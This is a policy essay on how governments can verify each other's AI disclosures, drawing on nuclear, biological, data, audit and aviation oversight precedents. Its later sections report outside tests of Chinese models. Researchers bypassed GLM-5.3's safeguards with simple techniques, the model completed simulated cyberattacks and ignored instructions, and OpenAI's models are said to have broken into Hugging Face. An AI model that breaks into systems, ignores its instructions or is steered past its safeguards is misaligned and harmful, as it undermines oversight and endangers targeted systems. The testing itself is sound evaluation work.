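Everyone involved in arms control assumed from the start that a state might lie, a problem that AI disclosure laws avoid. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep that promise. The agency doesn't do all the accounting itself. According to another IAEA document, the basic idea was that a national organization in each state would provide the basis for international checks.

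*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the standard terms. Paragraph 7 requires each state to keep accounts of its nuclear material, but also requires the agency's verification to include "independent measurements and observations". Under paragraph 31, the agency must "make full use" of the state's accounts and avoid duplicating work unnecessarily. If a plant reports 50 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors can weigh and sample some of it to check whether the accounts are accurate.

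Paragraph 81 of the IAEA text lists what the agency considers when it decides how often and how closely to inspect. One factor is how effective the state's accounting system is, including how far facility operators are "functionally independent" of it. Others include how promptly the state reports and how well its figures match the agency's own measurements.

In the paragraph, "independent" means that the people who run a plant don't also control its books, much as Gujarat's reform separated factories from their auditors. It doesn't mean that the accounting office is independent of the government, which would be of little use to inspectors who suspect the government. A state with careful, separate bookkeepers can get a lighter inspection, but good courts don't exempt any state from measurement entirely.

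This design was tested in 1992, when North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The agency's inspectors took samples, and laboratory analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions over several years. The agency obtained this evidence without a confession from a North Korean official or a newspaper investigation. But it couldn't force its way into the sites where it expected to find more evidence, and North Korea eventually built a bomb.

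The system also had a serious weakness, because inspectors mainly checked material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret program largely outside the places they routinely visited. The agency therefore began seeking wider access in 1997 through an additional agreement that states could choose to accept. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems, including this expanded one, although weaker predecessors had missed major violations. This is encouraging, but the record would not include violations that nobody detected.

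Military secrecy limits even this system. Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor, without giving the agency classified knowledge of that use. The United States and China, the two governments most worried about each other's AI programs, are recognized nuclear powers. They accept inspection only at civilian sites they offer, so they have never had to open their weapons programs to the agency.

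### Germ weapons that nobody counted

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but no outside body had the power to check their accuracy.

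The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and was one of its three official custodians. It also ran the largest germ weapons program in history, employing tens of thousands of people, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In its declarations, it described its work as peaceful or defensive and left out the weapons program.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Émigré newspapers soon reported rumors of an accident, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes that the security services would have confiscated. They published their findings only in 1993, after the Soviet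 Union had collapsed and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

Western governments learned much of what they knew about Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts who visited four of its sites in 1991 saw signs of weapons work, which their hosts denied. Russia acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program, but its account was incomplete.

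Biological weapons are harder to inspect than nuclear ones, partly for physical reasons. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a scientist can grow a large stock of anthrax from a tiny sample and destroy it before they arrive. AI is similar to biology because anyone with a copy of a model can make another, and much of the work has civilian uses. This makes inspection harder and gives readers less reason to trust a declaration nobody has checked. Filing forms every year did not make the Soviet Union's declarations more believable. Mandated AI disclosures have the same weakness when readers suspect the state itself, unless outsiders find something they can measure, such as computing hardware.

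### Citizens as inspectors

Perhaps a free country doesn't need foreign inspectors, because its own citizens will expose any cheating. The physicist Joseph Rotblat developed this idea for a world without nuclear weapons. His *Societal Verification* (1993) proposed a treaty that would give citizens the legal right and duty to tell an international authority if their government broke it. Earlier proposals had also included rewards and asylum for informants and their families. Scientists would also watch for suspicious signs, such as colleagues who suddenly stopped publishing.

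Rotblat cites a 1958 poll in six democracies. In every country, people clearly favored a duty to report secret nuclear weapons work, and at least half said they would report it themselves. Scientists and engineers were more willing than others, at 84% compared with 69%. But respondents risked nothing by saying yes to a pollster, and the question concerned a weapon that might end civilization. People may feel less certain about reporting an army's planning software.

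Rotblat concedes that citizens' reporting is "likely to be ineffective" in countries with little respect for individual liberty, but argues that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The treaty would also place international offices inside each country, where a worried engineer could report concerns. Neither the United States nor China has proposed anything similar for AI. In either country, an engineer who described a classified model to the other government would be committing a serious crime.

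No treaty bans most military AI either. A scientist in Rotblat's scheme would report their own government for a violation it had promised not to commit. An engineer working on a secret hacking model today may be doing lawful work that most of their fellow citizens would support, and has little reason to tell a rival government about it.

Israel imprisoned the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he gave details of its weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986, although the country had elections, independent courts and a lively press. When the secret is military, a democracy can punish disclosure almost as severely as a dictatorship can. Vanunu's disclosures gave the world its best evidence about the program, but few people will accept such a punishment.

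The American surveillance programs show how much courts depend on leaks. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one program because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had monitored them. That June, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. They revealed that another program had collected Americans' phone records under secret court orders since 2006. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorize the program, and Congress ended it in that form. American courts and legislators corrected the government only after Snowden broke the law, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

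Rotblat expected a secret nuclear program to be hard to hide because it would need many specialists. If, for example, each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret in any year, the chance that at least one talks within a year is about 63% with 1,000 insiders and about 5% with 50. If fear makes each person ten times less likely to talk, those figures fall to about 10% and 0.5%.

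The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected, which suggests that repression can lower the chance much further. The number of people involved may be a weaker safeguard against secret AI work than Rotblat hoped it would be against secret nuclear work. Training the largest models takes many people and a lot of hardware, but a small classified team can adapt an existing model for an attack. As AI agents do more of the work, the team can shrink further, and the agents are unlikely to tell a journalist about it.

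Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without an insider. Private analysts now use satellite photographs and online records to study nuclear sites around the world. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a workshop report from Princeton University, finds that most of these analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries that already worry the governments there. Chinese officials could fairly object that such monitoring exposes China's secrets more often than America's. According to the same report, negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered a clause based on Rotblat's idea but didn't adopt it.

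Social media gives citizens another way to report what they see, but WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* warns that they still risk arrest, that states control internet access and that false information spreads alongside the truth. A foreign government might receive a hundred posts about a secret model and be unable to tell which, if any, came from someone who had seen it.

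## How states have judged one another's regulators

No international body grades AI regulators, but governments have long judged one another's supervision of personal data, company accounts and aircraft. A company can lose the right to receive data, sell shares in New York or open an air route because a foreign government doesn't trust the company's home regulators.

### Personal data

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, companies can send personal data freely to a foreign country if the European Commission finds that the country protects such data adequately. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining data adequacy* that the protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to consider the rule of law, officials' access to personal data and whether the country has an effective independent supervisor. A legal analysis by Verfassungsblog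 (2026) argues that the supervisor's independence is a precondition for approval, not just one factor to weigh.

The Commission needs the agreement of member states' representatives to adopt a decision, and must review each decision at least every four years. The EU's Court of Justice can strike a decision down.

The United States has been the hardest case because it has no general federal privacy law, but many of the online services that Europeans use are American. According to Fortune (2025), the Commission repeatedly responded by accepting registers on which American companies promised to protect Europeans' data to EU standards. Companies certify themselves to the US Commerce Department, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that break their promises.

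The first such arrangement, Safe Harbor, began in 2000. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook couldn't protect his data from American intelligence agencies. The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both times it found that American surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

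The 2020 judgment, known as *Schrems II*, was based partly on concerns about independence. The United States had appointed an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance, but the ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state, had no special protection from dismissal and couldn't give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

President Biden then created a Data Protection Review Court, which can bind the agencies and whose judges the government may remove only for cause. The Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, partly because the review court is part of the American executive branch. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that Latombe also had to show that the decision affected him directly. This requirement makes it hard for an ordinary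 citizen to bring such a case.

The General Court dismissed Latombe's case in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, it appears to have judged American law and practice as they stood in July 2023. It therefore seems not to have considered President Trump's dismissal, in January 2025, of the Democratic members of a board that oversees surveillance programs. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled. A notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that he is asking it to annul both the judgment and the Commission's decision.

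In June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* removed the protection from dismissal that the Commission had cited as a sign of the FTC's independence. Schrems's advocacy group, noyb, counted 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on an independent FTC and called for an orderly withdrawal. Talus wrote to the Commission on behalf of the EU's data protection regulators, asking it to assess whether the ruling affects the framework (Talus 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). On 4 August the Commission said it would "carefully analyze" the question (Newman 2026, *EU Commission to study US court's Slaughter ruling*).

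The assessment was still going on more than three months later, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told a conference that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not surveillance. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC still had the power and duty to enforce companies' promises, and that a complaint would reach it only after a company had ignored several other remedies.

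Greenstein is right that the FTC can still act, but under the GDPR it also matters whether the FTC is free to act against a company the president wants to protect. The earlier remedies can settle most ordinary complaints, so the FTC's independence matters most for the few companies that ignore all of those remedies. State attorneys general might fill part of the gap, since they keep their own authority under state privacy and consumer laws, as Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) notes.

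The European Commission has strong commercial reasons to keep approving data transfers to the United States, and more than 3,700 organizations now use the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The Commission approved two earlier arrangements that the EU's Court of Justice later rejected, including Safe Harbor, which lasted 15 years. Both cases reached the court only because a private citizen complained. A foreign ministry deciding whether to trust American AI disclosures would face similar pressure to approve them, usually with no judge to check its reasoning.

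The EU also demands more of others than of itself. Its AI Office is part of the Commission, so it would struggle to pass a test that required an independent supervisor. American officials have long complained that the EU examines their surveillance programs while largely leaving its members' spy agencies alone. A mutual arrangement might seem fairer, and in November 2026 the EU and Kenya reported progress towards one for personal data, in which each would recognize the other's protection (McGrath and Kassait (2026), in *Joint press statement*).

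### Audits of Chinese companies

The American regulator that inspects auditors took a different approach to China. It demanded to see the auditors' papers for itself instead of trying to establish whether Chinese regulators were independent.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever the firms are based. For years China refused to let it inspect firms there, arguing in part that audit papers might contain state secrets. In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally concluded that it could not completely inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Fifteen firms there had signed audit reports for 191 companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion.

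By then Congress had passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, in 2020, months after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, revealed that it had fabricated more than $300 million in sales. Under the law, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing complete inspections, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must then act against companies that use the affected auditors, as the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains. The SEC must stop trading in those companies' shares after a set number of consecutive years without access, originally three and later cut by Congress to two. Because the ban is compulsory, Beijing had little reason to hope that American officials would quietly drop it.

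In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) called it only a first step. The PCAOB would consider its access complete only if it could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see audit papers with nothing removed, and question everyone who had worked on the audits. It then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for about nine weeks to test whether China would honor the agreement, and in December it concluded that access was complete.

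In May 2023 the PCAOB announced that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined, including all four by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and three of the four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In those seven, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its work. Erica Williams, who chaired the board, called the deficiency rates unacceptable but said they were similar to those found in first inspections in other countries.

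These results show that the inspectors had enough access to find embarrassing problems, including in types of audit that China had previously kept closed, such as those of large state-owned companies. They don't show that seven of the eight companies had published false accounts. They also don't show how common poor audits were in China, because inspectors usually select audits that look risky.

The board then fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Thomson Reuters reports a more recent order against a Hong Kong firm that had skipped a required quality review on all six audits in question.

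The most sensitive companies may have escaped this scrutiny. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave other reasons, including the cost of staying listed.

American politicians still doubt the agreement. In 2025 two Republican chairmen demanded an urgent briefing (House Select Committee on China (2025), in *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB*). Senator Rick Scott claimed in a letter that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some categories of information, which conflicts with the PCAOB's account of what its inspectors could see. In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says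 PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China that October and watched inspections in Shanghai, the first such visit by a head of the board. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China and that the arrangement depends on continued full access.

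China still decides whether to let the inspectors in, but a refusal would be obvious and would restart the process that leads to delisting. Foreign inspectors with similar access to the Cyberspace Administration's files could check whether developers' test results support the agency's approvals, but they couldn't find unrecorded incidents. To get that access, their governments would need leverage like the threat of delisting, which few have over a Chinese AI developer.

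### Aviation

In the early 1990s, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess foreign aviation authorities. The FAA checks whether each authority has adequate laws, enough trained staff and a working system for inspecting airlines and correcting problems. It uses standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. If an authority fails, the FAA puts its country in Category 2, and that country's airlines can't add routes to the United States.

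In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India, largely because India had too few qualified inspectors. India's cabinet approved 75 more, and the FAA restored its rating in April 2015. Mexico's downgrade lasted from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time Delta could not sell seats under its own name on flights operated by its partner Aeroméxico. Mexico's downgrade therefore hurt an American company too, which makes it harder to dismiss as protectionism.

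These assessments mostly measure competence. An authority with plenty of inspectors could pass even if a minister was able to call them off.

Other countries also had to decide how far to rely on the FAA. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, they accepted much of its work without repeating it. In October 2018, a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. They also found faults in maintenance and in the crew's response. The airline and its regulator had been easy to suspect because Indonesia was in Category 2 from 2007 to 2016. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

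China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The FAA said it had no basis for doing the same, but grounded the aircraft on 13 March. A party-state's regulator therefore made the right decision two days before the FAA did. This is only weak evidence of the Chinese regulator's general quality, because grounding Boeing's aircraft carried little political risk while China was in a trade war with the United States and developing a rival airliner.

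The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's, reviewed what had gone wrong and reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS. They also saw signs that some of the Boeing employees had been under undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA evaluators about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

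Independent courts, a free press and an elected legislature did not prevent this failure in the United States. The FAA relied too heavily on the company for information it should have checked, so nobody needed to order it to keep quiet. An AI regulator that accepts developers' own test results could fail in the same way. A foreign government would then be wrong to rely on a high rule-of-law score instead of checking the tests.

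The European Union Aviation Safety Agency refused to rely on the FAA's assessment when Boeing wanted to return the MAX to service. It did its own review and had its own pilots fly the aircraft. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, and the European agency followed in January 2021 with some extra conditions. China approved the necessary changes in December 2021, but its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

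American institutions did more to restore trust after the crashes than they had done to prevent them. Congressional investigators published Boeing's internal messages, and in 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over company employees who do certification work. Foreign regulators could see why the system had failed and whether anyone was fixing it. They still accepted much of the FAA's routine work but looked more closely at safety-critical systems. Governments could treat AI disclosures similarly, repeating the tests where an error would do the most harm and accepting other results on trust.

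### Published measures of independence

A government can't send inspectors everywhere, so it may start with measures that academics and nonprofits have already published. Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, created the best-known index of regulators' formal independence in 2002. Its 21 indicators cover such things as who appoints the regulator's head, how long the term lasts, who controls the budget and whether the government can overturn decisions. Gilardi groups the indicators under five headings, averages the scores within each, and averages the five results to get a number from 0 to 1.

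Anyone with the relevant law can repeat this exercise for an AI regulator, but the averages can hide a decisive weakness. A head whom the government can dismiss only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67 on the dismissal indicator, while one it can dismiss at will scores 0. Dismissal is one of six indicators under the heading for the agency's head and one of six under the heading for its board. A change like the one in *Slaughter* would therefore lower the whole index by

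*(2 × 0.67 / 6) / 5 ≈ 0.04.*

The president gained the power to dismiss every commissioner, but the FTC's score would fall by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A foreign official should look at the individual indicators, especially those on dismissal and on overturning decisions, rather than rely on the total score.

The index also measures only formal independence, as set out in law. Martino Maggetti compared 16 European regulators in 2007 and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, who used a larger sample in 2013, found that legal protection tended to make regulators more independent. These findings are compatible, since legal protection can help on average and still fail in particular agencies.

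Economists have tried to measure how independent central banks actually are by counting how often their governors are replaced. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published such a count in 1992, which showed that Argentina had replaced its governor almost once a year over four decades. They suggested that more than about one change every four or five years is a warning sign, because governors then serve for less time than most elected governments. In poorer countries, turnover predicted inflation better than the wording of central bank laws did.

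Low turnover is much harder to interpret. A regulator may keep the job for ten years because no politician can dismiss them, or because they have never given one a reason to. China's Cyberspace Administration had three directors in its first decade. That is two changes in ten years, about the rate at which the economists began to worry, but a lower rate would hardly have been proof that the agency was independent of the Party.

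The timing of officials' departures is more revealing. Cukierman and Webb later counted how often central bank governors left within six months of a change of government. For an AI regulator, a reader could also count departures soon after a large fine or an embarrassing report. Each case deserves a closer look, because there are only a few directors to count and some people simply retire.

The World Justice Project, a nonprofit based in Washington, publishes a much broader index of the rule of law. It surveys households and local experts, mostly lawyers and academics, and scores each country from 0 to 1 on eight factors, including constraints on government powers, corruption, regulatory enforcement, civil and criminal justice, and order and security. In the 2024 edition, Denmark scored 0.90, Germany 0.83, France about 0.73, the United States 0.70 (falling to 0.68 in 2025), Hungary about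 0.5 and China 0.48.

Hungary and China have almost the same score on this index, although Hungary has contested elections and the EU's Court of Justice can rule against its government. One reason is that all eight factors count equally. China scores about 0.8 for order and security, largely because it has little violent crime, but only about 0.3 for constraints on government powers. Without order and security, its average would fall to about 0.43. A foreign reader of AI disclosures should care much more about whether anyone can constrain the government than about the level of violent crime.

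Survey respondents may also be afraid to criticize their government to a stranger, which would raise the scores of repressive countries, while experts may be influenced by a country's reputation. The questions on regulation cover familiar subjects such as workplaces, public health and pollution, not classified technology. A country could score well for its ordinary courts even if those courts have almost no power over its intelligence agencies.

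These indices are most useful for choosing which questions to ask next. If a country's score for constraints on government falls sharply, for example, a foreign official can check whether anyone has pressured its AI regulator. A score of 0.70 doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that the government suppresses reports, because the index doesn't measure that.

### Certifying a country's AI regulation

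*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would judge countries' AI regulation much as the FAA assesses aviation authorities. It would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to write agreed minimum standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. National regulators would still license and inspect developers.

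Other countries would enforce the system through trade. They could ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export specialized chips to them. The proposal also suggests making such restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government would have to act to avoid punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues concede that this version could collapse if a few large markets left. Either the United States or China could probably cause that alone.

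A good reason to leave inspection to national regulators is that foreign inspectors who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety might also learn how to copy its models. But the certifier would then have to depend on what each regulator chose to show it. In small countries without the necessary experts, the certifier could inspect developers directly if the government asked. Trager and colleagues expected the United States and China to build their own regulators, so the countries that others most want to check would be the least likely to request direct inspection.

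The proposal covers only civilian AI and leaves out anything built under a state's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. It also faces a bigger political problem than nuclear inspectors did, because the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, while the leading AI states have more divergent interests. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. This might persuade them to join, but it would also give them a say in their own assessments.

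The certification criteria cover standards and the capacity to enforce them, but don't explicitly include independence from the government. If the government suppressed three quarters of all warnings, as in the earlier worked example, a certificate of competence would do little to make clean reports more convincing. A clean report would raise a foreign official's confidence in a developer from 70% to only 73%. If the certifier could establish that the government suppressed no more than a quarter of warnings, a clean report would raise that confidence to about 85%.

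If a certifier required every regulator to have a head whom the law protects from dismissal at will by politicians, China would fail, as would any American regulator built like the FTC, and the EU's AI Office might too. A certifier that rejected all three would have little influence over the most advanced developers, so certifiers would have to give more weight to how regulators behave.

The PCAOB's conditions are a useful model for a certifier, which could choose files at random, see them without deletions and question the inspectors in private. As well as successful investigations, it should ask for abandoned ones and find out who decided to stop them. If a regulator had punished ten small companies but dropped every case against a national champion, the certifier would have something specific to investigate. Officials could still destroy a file or tell their staff what to say, so the certifier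 should also compare the files with complaints from rivals and foreign victims.

A state could test the competence of another state's regulator more directly with planted errors. A developer might agree to file a report containing a false test result, and within the regulator only its head would know. If the staff missed most of these errors, their approval of other reports would be weak evidence that those reports were accurate. The same test would reveal much less about political interference, because no minister would have a real secret to protect. Past cases in which the government had something to lose are better evidence of that, even though there may be only a handful.

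A certifier also needs to respond to events. The Commission was still assessing the consequences of *Slaughter* nearly five months after the ruling. An AI certifier could commit in advance to a new assessment within 60 days whenever a government dismissed a regulator's head, sharply cut the regulator's budget or took away its power to publish. It could suspend the certificate if the government didn't cooperate.

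Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Financial Action Task Force, which judges countries' efforts against money laundering on 11 separate outcomes. In 2016 it gave the United States the top mark on four outcomes but the lowest on one, because criminals could too easily hide behind anonymous companies. An AI certifier could likewise grade a regulator separately on detecting dangerous models, punishing false reports and handling cases that embarrass the government. China's Cyberspace Administration might then get a good mark on making companies test chatbots before release and a bad one on reporting accidents that involve the army.

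## Evidence that does not depend on the enforcing state

A foreign government that doesn't trust the enforcer can sometimes run its own tests on the model. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a foreign institute can run the models on its own computers, where neither the developer nor the Chinese government can watch or stop the tests.

### Chinese models on foreign servers

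The US Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026, CAISI compared its own results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with those Z.ai had published. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, in science and mathematics. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude, but on a private CAISI software test GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than an older version of Claude.

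The larger gap was that Z.ai had reported no results on hacking, on safeguards against misuse, or on attacks that hijack an AI agent, for example through a planted email. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. However, none of the published hijacking attacks worked on it. This favorable finding makes it harder for a Chinese reader to dismiss the unfavorable ones as an American agency's bias against a Chinese company.

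DeepSeek's disclosures about its V4 model show how a developer can mislead without reporting a false number. V4 looked roughly level with the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI found that it lagged behind them on other tests. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look bad.

Z.ai disclosed more about its next model, GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai said the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Japan's AI Safety Institute later measured 52.1%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), and CAISI got about 61% by counting the best of three attempts at each task. Z.ai's figure was therefore about right. But a high score also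 helps Z.ai advertise the model, so its accuracy here is weak evidence that it would admit to an accident that made it look careless.

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 3.8%, well below its predecessor, because it submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The score rose to 52.1% after the institute changed three settings, mostly to do with how the testing software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. A less careful agency might have accepted the first result and told its ministers that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless.

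Even careful testers get slightly different results. GLM-5.2 scored 17.5% on ExploitBench in the first Japanese run and 21% in the second, 21.4% in CAISI's July assessment, and 24% in a later comparison by the American and British institutes. A gap of a few points between a disclosure and an outside test is therefore not evidence that the disclosure was dishonest.

Outsiders have also tested Z.ai's promises. Z.ai said it would strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the weights and reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got around the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone who doubts the result can download the model and repeat the tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model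 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests.

Testing is harder before a developer publishes the weights. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, a few days before its planned weight release. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few hacking tests, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

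China also has an independent monitor, the Beijing organization Concordia AI. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes how it tests models from 15 developers worldwide for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

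Concordia is subject to Chinese secrecy law, so an American official can't treat its findings as fully independent verification. But its unfavorable findings are more credible than favorable ones would be, and it measures American and Chinese models the same way.

None of these tests can show what a developer keeps in-house or how it trained a model. CAISI also warned that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.ai's own service than on CAISI's servers, especially in tests of safeguards. The tests therefore replace a disclosure about what a released model can do, but they do not make a disclosure about a secret model or an internal accident any more credible.

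### American models behind locked doors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so a Chinese institute has to send its questions to the company's servers, where the company can see them and cut off the account. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China, though Concordia's monitor covers both.

A tester with a normal account also sees the model with all its safeguards on. The French nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The refusals are a good sign for the safeguards, but they hide what the model could do for someone who got around them. CAISI tests American models with many of the safeguards switched off, and the British institute could use such versions in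 the joint Kimi study, but an official in Beijing would have to trust their reported results.

The American government can remove even the public version of a model. In June 2026 it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, and on 23 June Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the administration was still debating how best to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos is a version of Fable without the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic lets only vetted organizations use it. Foreign testers therefore depend on both the company and Washington for access, and they are least likely to get access to Mythos, which would best show the danger.

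China may also restrict access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October and took comments until 15 November. The draft covers models that contain restricted technology when a company deploys them overseas. It does not cover access through apps and websites or technology that is already public, so foreigners could keep testing the models they have downloaded. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Exporters have had to register some transfers since the day of the announcement.

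The draft would completely ban the export of core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defense or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Developers probably wouldn't have published such systems anyway. What happens to the next flagship model matters more. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Beijing may regulate open models in tiers by risk, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. Foreign testers would then probably lose access to the most dangerous models first.

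That might be sensible policy. The British AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a developer can't recall open weights and that users can permanently remove their safeguards. A foreign government may have to choose between a dangerous model that everyone can inspect and one that stays safely in China but leaves the government relying on the CAC's word.

### Comparing what a company files in different places

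A developer that sells in several countries has to describe the same models and incidents to several regulators. Someone who holds two of its filings can compare facts that should match, such as the date the company discovered an incident or the version of the model involved.

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues made such a comparison in medicine, checking the antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the American drug regulator against those published in journals. The regulator judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36, three were published with clearly unfavorable results, 11 were presented as positive, and 22 were not published.

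A mismatch between a company's AI filings in different jurisdictions may have an innocent explanation, because the laws define incidents differently. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without meeting California's reporting threshold, while the European Commission demanded information about the same attack. A match is also weak evidence, since a company can copy a lie from one form to another. If an honest company's filings always match and a dishonest company's match nine times out of ten, a match raises an official's confidence that the company is honest from 70% to only 72%.

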